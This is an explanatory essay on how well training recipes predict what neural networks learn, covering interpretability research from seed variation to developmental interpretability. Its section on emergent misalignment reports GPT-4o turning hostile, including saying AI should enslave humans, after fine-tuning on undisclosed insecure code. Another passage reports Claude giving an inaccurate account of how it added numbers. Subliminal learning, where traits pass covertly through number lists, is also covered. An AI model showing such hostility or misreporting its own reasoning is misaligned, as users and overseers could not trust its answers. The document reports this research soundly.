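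A full training run may behave differently from fine-tuning. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. The new runs also differ in data order. The paper compares test performance, internal representations and the movement of the weights across runs, and finds training "largely stable", with some exceptions. This supports generalizing from one Pythia model to another, but scores on the standard test in McCoy and colleagues' experiment were also stable, even though the models had learned quite different strategies.

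The seed may matter most for abilities that only some models acquire. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as handling sequences longer than those in training, answering multiple-choice questions, and generalizing rules of grammar. They found that models trained with different seeds could fall into two groups, one that had acquired the ability and one that had not. The proportion that acquire the ability changes gradually as models grow.

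Suppose that one run in ten succeeds at a small size and six in ten at a larger size. A developer who trains one model at each size will most likely see either a sudden breakthrough or no progress, depending on the seeds, and neither result would reveal the gradual change in the odds. Zhao and colleagues observed both sharp and smooth improvement under different seeds, even when they used a continuous measure of loss instead of counting right answers. Model size and the rest of the recipe may thus determine how likely a model is to have an ability, but not whether a given model has it.

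### One picture, two networks

Diagnostic tests can distinguish networks only if their outputs differ on some input. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks whose outputs are the same on every input that matters. Each network draws a picture by calculating each pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourite images from a set of variations and the site mutated them further. Over many generations, visitors bred images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

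Kumar and colleagues trained networks to reproduce these finished images using ordinary gradient descent, scoring every pixel of a 256 × 256 image at each of 100,000 steps. The networks learned to reproduce the images easily, but their internal representations did not resemble those of the Picbreeder networks. The network trained on the butterfly copied it perfectly, yet its internal representation lacked the butterfly's symmetry and looked more like a collection of separate tricks.

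Picbreeder's visitors selected among mutations without a fixed target, while gradient descent fitted the final picture from the start. Because the search methods differed, the comparison can't show that one recipe leads to two mechanisms. But it is evidence that even checking a network's output at all 65,536 pixels would not reveal how the network produces it. Kumar and colleagues attribute the internal difference to the path each search took.

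### Signs of convergence

There is also evidence that differently trained networks become alike. Simon and colleagues describe convolutional and transformer image generators that make nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. They also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, which holds that networks' representations converge towards a common one as the networks become larger and more capable. Huh and colleagues found this similarity even between vision models and language models, which learn from different kinds of data.

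One way to compare two networks is to give them the same items, sometimes in different forms, such as photographs for one network and their captions for the other. For each item, researchers list the other items with the most similar activations in each network, then count how many appear on both lists. For example, the lists for a cat overlap if both networks place its photograph or caption near those of the same animals. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

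Evidence that networks converge depends heavily on the measure used. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which common measures mislead. The score that unrelated networks get by chance depends on their width. And when researchers report the best match between any two layers, deeper networks have more chances of a good one. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304. After correcting for both effects, Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that the overall arrangements converge, but the agreement about neighbourhoods remained significant. They add that similarity between representations has no natural scale, so their results address whether there is evidence of convergence, not how complete it is.

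The surviving agreement is also fairly loose. Suppose one network places three items at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the third item is much farther from the others in the second. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) required shared neighbours to be about equally far apart, or about equally similar, in both networks. Under a strict version of this requirement, agreement fell to around 5%.

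Even a closer match would not fully determine the mechanism. Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles but use them differently, and McCoy and colleagues' 100 models learned different strategies despite starting from the same pretrained weights.

### What remains unknown when the seed is fixed

Repeating one of McCoy and colleagues' runs with the same seed and exactly repeatable arithmetic will produce the same model, with the same score on the diagnostic test. If the seed counts as part of the recipe, the models with different strategies come from recipes that differ only in that number.

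However, even with a fixed seed, there is no known way to predict which strategy the model will learn, so researchers have to train it and test it. If they find that swapped sentences fool the model, they still have to work out which of its parts are responsible. This can be hard even when a network is tiny and no randomness is left.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, released a collection of such networks as *AlgZoo* (2026). They perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights, but they do not fully understand the next largest on which they have spent substantial effort, which has 432. They published the models as a challenge, and an outsider reported an attempt to interpret one of them in a comment on LessWrong.

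The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers, one at a time, and has to report the position of the second largest. For the shorter list 3, 8, 5, 1, the answer is the third position. A programmer could do this in a few lines of code by tracking the two largest numbers so far and their positions. The network instead keeps 16 running values. It uses 16 weights to bring in each new number, 256 to update the running values at each step, and 160 to turn the final values into a score for each of the ten positions.

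This network lacks most of the features that usually make networks hard to understand. All its weights would fit on a page, and they don't store facts about balloons or clowns that might be hard to describe briefly. To meet ARC's demanding test of understanding, a person must use the structure of the weights to estimate how often the network is right, at least as accurately as they could by running it on many random lists with the same amount of computing. ARC's researchers would consider this a major breakthrough for most of the larger models in the collection, including this one. OPEN-1B has about 3.7 million times as many weights as this network.

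## What the recipe did and did not predict in large language models

Nobody understands a large language model as fully as ARC's researchers understand their 32-weight network. But people who rely on large language models still need to know where they are likely to fail, and reasoning from the training recipe has helped predict this.

### Accuracy on improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned from the training objective. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text, so they expected it to be more accurate when the correct answer was probable as a piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because a coded message has only one correct decoding, however odd it is. The rot-13 cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one 13 places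 further along the alphabet, so "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer".

Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how probable the message is in general. A perfect decoder would give every wrong message a fit of zero, so the second factor would not matter. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives near misses a fit above zero, so a probable wrong message can beat an improbable right one. GPT-4, for example, decoded a message ending "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". Suppose the model's fit is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.05 for "own", but "own" is a thousand times as probable in that position. The product of the two factors is then more than 50 times as large for "own".

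To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with improbable ones, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. It put reversed lists of words back in order with 97% accuracy when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was a jumble.

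They also expected better results on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of two. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Reverse order isn't harder in general, since GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, which people mention about equally often.

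In one exception to the predicted pattern, GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with rot-13, although rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the public text collection that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that OpenAI's training text may contain a different mix of documents, but they could not check because they did not have that text.

OpenAI later changed the recipe by using reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems step by step. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on rot-13 ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from first letters with 76% accuracy and from second letters with 3%, while o1 scored 100%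 and 99.9%. But o1 produced far more intermediate text for the second-letter version, and a gap reappeared when the researchers gave it harder lists to sort.

McCoy and colleagues think one should expect this from a model trained both to reason and to predict text. That is plausible, but it is easier to argue after seeing the results, because their reasoning doesn't determine how large either effect will be. The figures date from 2024 and do not measure the accuracy of current models.

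The prediction concerns a tendency in behaviour. McCoy and colleagues place it at Marr's level of the task, and they do not claim that a language model computes the two factors in Bayes' rule. Different mechanisms could produce the same tendency. One network might shift every letter correctly and then replace an unlikely word in a later layer. Another might have memorized what common words look like in rot-13 and guess the others. Both would do worse on improbable messages, but an engineer could repair the first by suppressing the later step, while the second would need to learn the cipher.

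### Two routes to a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for mechanisms directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They built a replacement for part of the model. It approximately reproduces the original's activations using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can label many of them. For each prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They then suppressed or added features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the tracing implied.

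When Claude calculates 36 + 59, it uses two routes in parallel. The first estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The second finds only the final digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate what is in effect an entry in a memorized addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, because a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and many sums end in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

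This resembles the method McCracken and colleagues found in small networks, which also combine several partial clues to find an answer. A number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Yet when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever weight changes reduced its error.

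Someone who read the training text would have found the schoolbook method of addition many times and could reasonably have expected the model to use it. But the objective rewards the correct digits however the network computes them. Here the data were a better guide to what the model would write about addition than to how it would add.

The same table entry is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. A person might have guessed from the training data that the model would learn to date journal volumes, but the researchers learned from the activations that it does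 so with a part it also uses for arithmetic.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

One might expect a model trained to predict one word at a time to write verse the same way, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues initially hypothesized this, even though they worked at the company that trained the model they studied.

Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, and they also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a word that could lead to "habit". Intervening on the planned words changed the rhyme only when done at the line break.

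In a further test on 25 poems, the researchers activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the next line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In one poem, a line about a peaceful night became one about a lone white rabbit.

With hindsight, the recipe allows for this. Training reduces the error over all the words of a text, and later positions in a transformer can use activations from earlier ones. Gradient descent can therefore strengthen a computation at the line break because it helps to predict a word seven places later. A LessWrong discussion, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, gives a smaller example with the word "astronomer". A model choosing between "a" and "an" does better if it has already computed which noun will follow.

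But the same recipe could also produce a model that improvises its rhymes. Both arguments are reasonable, and only examining the activations could decide between them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model improvised the rest or their method missed the plans.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why an attention head moves information from one position and not another. The interventions are good evidence that these mechanisms operate in the examples, but they don't show how typical the mechanisms are.

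### A shared workspace

Some of the structure that researchers have found inside language models is much more general than a method for one task. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

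J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and E is the average. The model has a fixed matrix that converts final activations into a score for each word. Combining this matrix with J_ℓ gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word at some point. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention something from the role that thing plays in one particular sentence. J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that a few of these directions can form.

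The directions do more than prepare words for output. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, such replacements produced the corresponding new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single replacement of "France" with "China" also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

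Other abilities barely depend on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active directions throughout the middle layers reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step to nearly zero, but the model judged the sentiment of a text about as well as before.

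Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain's many specialized processes work separately, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

They write that it was not obvious in advance that a language model would develop anything similar. The architecture gave a reason to doubt it, because the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers only once for each word. But the demands of the task gave a reason to expect a workspace, since a network can store an intermediate result once in a shared format and many later parts can read it. Nobody had calculated from the architecture or the task that the workspace would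 begin about a third of the way through the layers, hold around 25 active directions at a time, and account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), nobody designed the J-space, and it is present before the company trains the model to act as an assistant. Next-word prediction therefore seems enough to produce it.

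The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so some connection with what the model can report is built into the method. To address this, the researchers also constructed representations of the unstated concepts without the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they also prevented the outside part from influencing the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in only 6% of trials. This is strong evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning. The lens is incomplete, however, because its basic form detects only concepts that correspond to a single token.

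### Insecure code and hostile answers

Fine-tuning should be easier to reason about than a full training run, because people can often read all the added data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant responds to a request for coding help with code that contains an undisclosed security flaw. The examples express no views about humans or AI. On a selected set of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

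The researchers trained other versions of the model to find out what caused the misalignment. One was trained on secure code and gave no misaligned answers. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for the flaws for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It did not become broadly misaligned either, so the flawed code was not sufficient by itself. A third was trained to comply with harmful requests. It accepted such requests more readily than the insecure-code model but was much less likely to give hostile answers to ordinary questions, which suggests that the insecure code did something other than weaken the model's refusals.

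Before publishing, Betley and colleagues tested whether experts could have foreseen this. They gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans.

The controls suggest an explanation. The training examples fit both an assistant that writes insecure code but is otherwise normal and one that is malicious toward its users. When the user has asked for the flaws, the examples no longer point to malice. This explanation fits the results but does not identify what changed inside the model.

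Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI investigated that in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by comparing the model's features before and after fine-tuning. Several features associated with misaligned characters had become more active. The most important, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary training text. Increasing it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and decreasing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. Anna Soligo and colleagues found a comparable direction in a smaller open model, and removing it also reduced misalignment in versions fine-tuned on different harmful data.

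These features make the result much easier to understand. The model already had a representation of malicious characters from its earlier training, and fine-tuning on insecure code made that representation more active. Nobody could have learned this from the 6,000 examples alone, because the representation was in GPT-4o. The recipe for a fine-tuning run includes the starting weights, so even if the new data is simple, the recipe includes a large network that nobody has fully explained.

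Some of the outcome may be predictable from those starting weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on evaluation questions before narrow fine-tuning, and found that they could use these to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and evaluation prompts in moderately to highly similar ways. No strong run under a different learning schedule fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned in general, so the effect does not appear to depend on one particular schedule.

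Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence of a gap in current theory than of a limit on what can be predicted in principle. The experts had no theory of how a change in one kind of answer would spread to others. Researchers are now finding parts of one, and some use internal directions to screen training data in advance. But they make these predictions by measuring the starting model's activations rather than by reading its recipe.

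### Traits transmitted through numbers

In subliminal learning, even a perfect reader of the fine-tuning data would learn almost nothing from it. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025), who named the effect, instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

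*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version with cats, where a typical list contains numbers such as 845, 778 and 982. A student trained on such lists may name cats and also answer in cat puns. The effect occurs reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also produced it in smaller open models.

When Cloud and colleagues used different models as teacher and student, the trait generally failed to pass between models with different starting weights. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same weights. These results are evidence against the idea that the numbers contain a code for owls that any sufficiently skilled reader could decipher.

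A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and the student start out identical, and a small training step that gives the teacher its trait moves its weights by d. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on number prompts change with each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

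d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction in every respect that the two steps share, including the change that produced the trait.

A model with two weights, u and v, illustrates this. Let u + v be its output on number prompts and u its preference for owls. The teacher and student both start with u = 0 and v = 0. Training on owls raises the teacher's u to 0.1, so its number output also becomes 0.1. Gradient descent trains the student to match this output by raising both weights equally, to 0.05. The student now has a slight preference for owls, though it has trained only on numbers. A student that started with u = 0.3 and v = 0 and trained on the same numbers would lower its output from 0.3 to 0.1 and end with u = 0.2, a weaker preference for owls than it started with.

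Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small training step. The proof doesn't fully cover their main experiment, where the teacher's preference for owls came from an instruction rather than a change in its weights, and the student trained for many steps. The proof also doesn't predict how strong the trait will be.

The numbers alone cannot reveal how training on them will affect a model, even in principle, because identical data can push different starting models in opposite directions, as the two-weight example shows. For someone with the whole recipe, including the starting weights and the model that generated the data, the obstacles are calculation and theory. People could have derived the direction of the first step mathematically before the experiment if they had thought to ask.

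Other details of the recipe may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. LoRA can't explain every case, since Cloud and colleagues also produced a form of subliminal learning in a small image classifier without it. Outsiders cannot easily test the claim on the commercial models in which the effect is most reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

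## Developmental interpretability: following mechanisms as they form

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Where developers have saved checkpoints, researchers can make many such comparisons over a whole training run. Developmental interpretability uses these comparisons to study how a network's internal structure forms. Checkpoints may help partly because researchers who see only the finished network can easily be wrong about what a part is for. The benefit isn't obvious, though, since each checkpoint is another network that nobody has explained.

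### Leftovers in a finished network

Naomi Saphra made this argument in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). Saphra thinks that researchers who study only finished networks risk misreading them, much as Europeans thought for centuries that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was being hospitable. People who know how cuckoos evolved can see that the cuckoo has tricked the bird. A structure in a network may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone. Early in training, language models mostly learn which words tend to follow which, and they learn grammar later. A structure that served the early strategy may remain after the model has stopped using that strategy, and other structures may be side effects that were never useful.

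The natural test is to disable the structure and see whether performance drops. In a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra explains how this test can mislead. Suppose some attention heads were useful early in training, and the rest of the network then adjusted to their presence, with some parts cancelling the noise they add. Disabling the heads would hurt performance even if the model no longer relied on what they compute. The test can also hide a structure's importance, because a finished network may work without a structure that it needed in order to learn its final method, just as a species may need webbing for gliding before it can evolve wings.

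Checkpoints can also show that a structure was present before training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, gave strings of nested brackets to Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. They fitted linear formulas, called probes, to read facts about the brackets from the model's activations. They could read how many brackets were open quite accurately (R² = 0.86) at step 0, when all the weights were still random. For the distance back to the last unmatched bracket, R² rose from 0.03 to 0.68 during training. Someone who probed only the finished model might have attributed both results to training.

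Juneja, Saphra and colleagues had found clusters of fine-tuned models with different strategies. Saphra later used earlier checkpoints to test whether models in the weaker cluster were just slower to reach the better one. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, so most of them were not moving from the weaker cluster to the better one, although some models did.

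She acknowledges limits to her claim. Watching training can't establish causes, because doing so requires experiments. Biologists studying antibiotic resistance, for example, deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics, and Lenski's group had to replay evolution from frozen samples to learn that history mattered. Also, some simple claims, such as that a neuron is active when a certain property is present, can be supported without studying the network's training history.

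### Suppressing a structure during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) combined checkpoints with an intervention. They studied BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. When "builds" is hidden in "The bird builds nests", for example, one head attends mostly to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". Researchers had known about this structure since 2019 but had conflicting evidence about its importance. Pruning these heads did more damage than pruning others, but across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate significantly with grammatical ability.

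Chen and colleagues trained BERT again with three seeds and measured, at each checkpoint, how well the heads' attention matched the grammatical links between words. The match improved abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, while the loss fell steeply. Shortly afterwards, the models began to do well on BLiMP, which tests whether a model scores a grammatical sentence higher than a similar ungrammatical one.

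This order of events suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but both could depend on something else. To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the objective:

L = L₀ + c Σ γ(i, j).

L₀ is the usual loss, γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically related words, and the sum covers all such pairs in the text. A positive c penalizes the structure and a negative c rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages were as follows.

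| Grammatical attention | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Neither the structure nor the grammatical ability made its sudden jump when the penalty stayed on. Both appeared earlier when Chen and colleagues promoted the structure, though the models ended up worse at predicting words. These interventions are much better evidence than the order of events, and they test learning, which disabling heads in a finished model cannot do. They are still not conclusive about grammar in particular, because grammatically related words are often informative about each other for other reasons, and the penalty discouraged attention between them whatever the reason. The models trained with the penalty also scored well above the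 50% expected from guessing, so they had some other way to handle many of the sentences.

The effect of the penalty depended on when it ended. Without the grammatical heads, the models switched to another strategy at around 6,000 steps. If the penalty ended well before then, the structure still appeared, sooner and more strongly than usual. If it lasted much longer, the sudden jump never happened. The worst models were those whose penalty ended during the switch. Brief suppression gave a small advantage, but this was no longer significant in longer runs. In all these runs the objective was back to normal for most of training, so no one could have predicted from the final objective alone which models would have the structure.

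### How induction heads form

The standard example of a mechanism that appears abruptly is the circuit that completes "Marie" with "Curie" when the full name has occurred earlier in the text. The circuit has two attention heads, a previous-token head followed by an induction head, which copies the continuation. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) made the circuit well known by connecting it with in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

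*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) followed the induction circuit through the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights. For the first 900 steps, the model mainly learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens, which required it to use token positions. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. Induction heads formed in the second layer between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and in-context learning improved at the same time.

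The circuit formed less abruptly than the model's outputs suggested. The heads that would make it up had started to use the same part of the residual stream before step 6,500, when the circuit was not yet visible in their attention patterns or in the model's outputs. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in the network that adds by rotating angles. Its test accuracy jumped, but the rotations had been growing gradually for thousands of steps.

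In both cases the researchers could tell when the mechanism formed because someone had already explained how it worked. They found the induction heads by scoring each head on how much attention it gave to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They could not have tracked an undescribed mechanism this way, because no score for it would have existed.

### The local learning coefficient

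Researchers at Timaeus, an organization that studies developmental interpretability, look for such changes with the local learning coefficient, λ, which they can measure without already knowing the mechanism. It measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near a trained solution. If the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss, λ is low. The measure comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the parameters give the same function.

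The exact definition uses volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above that of the trained network. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In simple cases m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and λ is just the power of ε at which the volume shrinks.

The model with two weights from the owl example illustrates this. Its output on number prompts was u + v. Suppose the correct output is 0, the loss is (u + v)², and training has ended at u = 0 and v = 0. The loss stays below ε as long as u + v is between −√ε and √ε, which gives a diagonal strip of points. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the length of the strip depends only on how large a neighbourhood we consider. Its width is proportional to √ε. The area is therefore proportional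 to ε^½, and λ = ½. If the loss were u² + v² instead, any change to the weights would raise it. The points with a loss below ε would form a circle with an area of πε, so λ would be 1.

In general, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, a direction in which it rises only as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction in which it doesn't change adds nothing. A network with 3 million weights would have a λ of 1.5 million if the loss rose quadratically in every direction, but real networks have much lower values.

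Nobody can measure volumes in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers take samples. Starting from a checkpoint w*, they repeatedly take a gradient step, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards w*. They then compare the average loss of the sampled weights with the loss at the checkpoint:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

Here n is the number of examples, and together with the setting β it controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the pull is weak, the sampled values of u + v in the diagonal strip example follow a bell curve, and their squares average 1/(2nβ). Multiplying this average by nβ gives the correct value, ½.

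The result depends on how far the samples can move from the checkpoint. They must move far enough to cover the region around the solution but not so far that they reach other solutions (*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, 2025).

### Stages of training

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect training to proceed in stages, though strictly for Bayesian learning and not for gradient descent. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. With n examples, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

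nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss in that region. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A, but its λ is higher by 5. B becomes the better choice when 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, which happens at about 4,200 examples. Before that point the learner favours the simpler solution, and after it the more accurate one, so a gradual increase in data can produce a sudden change.

Hoogland and colleagues used this as an analogy for ordinary training. They estimated λ at checkpoints of their language model and divided training where the curve levelled off, at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. They used no information about attention heads to find these boundaries, but the boundaries roughly matched separate measurements of how the circuit formed. Training with other seeds gave similar divisions.

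They repeated the analysis on a transformer with about 50,000 weights, trained on sequences of inputs and outputs, with a different linear rule relating them in each sequence. The network first learned to answer zero, which is the best prediction that ignores the sequence, and then learned to infer the rule. After 40,000 training steps, it got worse at sequences with unusually large inputs, but the average loss did not reveal this because the network kept improving on typical sequences. Over the same period, λ fell and many weights in the last normalization layer dropped to zero.

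The coefficient showed when these changes happened, but researchers had to use other measurements to interpret each stage, and in both networks they found no significant change that would account for the final stage. They also can't fully explain why λ sometimes falls. In the usual Bayesian account, and in the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, solutions become more complex as learning proceeds, so λ should rise. The links between changes in λ and changes in structure are correlations, since Hoogland and colleagues did not intervene to test whether the two have a common cause.

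A refined version of the coefficient applies to a single attention head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured how much freedom a chosen part of the network has when the rest stays fixed, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. According to Ji and colleagues, the refined coefficient can separate heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms are already known. Researchers then have to find out what each group does.

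### Susceptibilities and choosing the data

A head's freedom to vary also depends on the data, and this dependence contains more information than a single coefficient. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called susceptibility, named after the physical quantity for how a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field. A head's susceptibility to a token measures how the head's freedom would change if that token, in its context, had slightly more weight in the training data.

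Researchers can estimate this without retraining. They sample small changes to the head's weights and record two numbers for each: the rise in the average loss, ΔL, and the loss on the token in question, ℓ, minus the average loss, L. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If χ is negative, the changes that do most harm to the model overall tend to do even more harm to its prediction of this token.

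Hoogland and colleagues' language model has 16 heads, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Baker and colleagues looked for the strongest patterns in a large table of these values. The second strongest pattern separated tokens that continue a repeated phrase from other tokens, and the heads of the induction circuit from other heads. The method rediscovered this known circuit without being set up to look for induction, so it could in principle find unknown circuits too. However, Baker and colleagues still needed the existing scores for induction heads to recognize what they had found.

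Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran the same calculation in reverse, to choose data that would produce a desired structure. If a small change dh in the weighting of the data changes the structural measurements by dμ = χ dh, the smallest change in the data that would produce a wanted dμ is

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the table χ, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square table has.

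They first used this to control the induction circuit. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with it by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models for each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 4, they formed earlier, and a model often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. Removing these tokens from the loss also affected how the model responded to numbers and parts of words, so the intervention was not perfectly precise.

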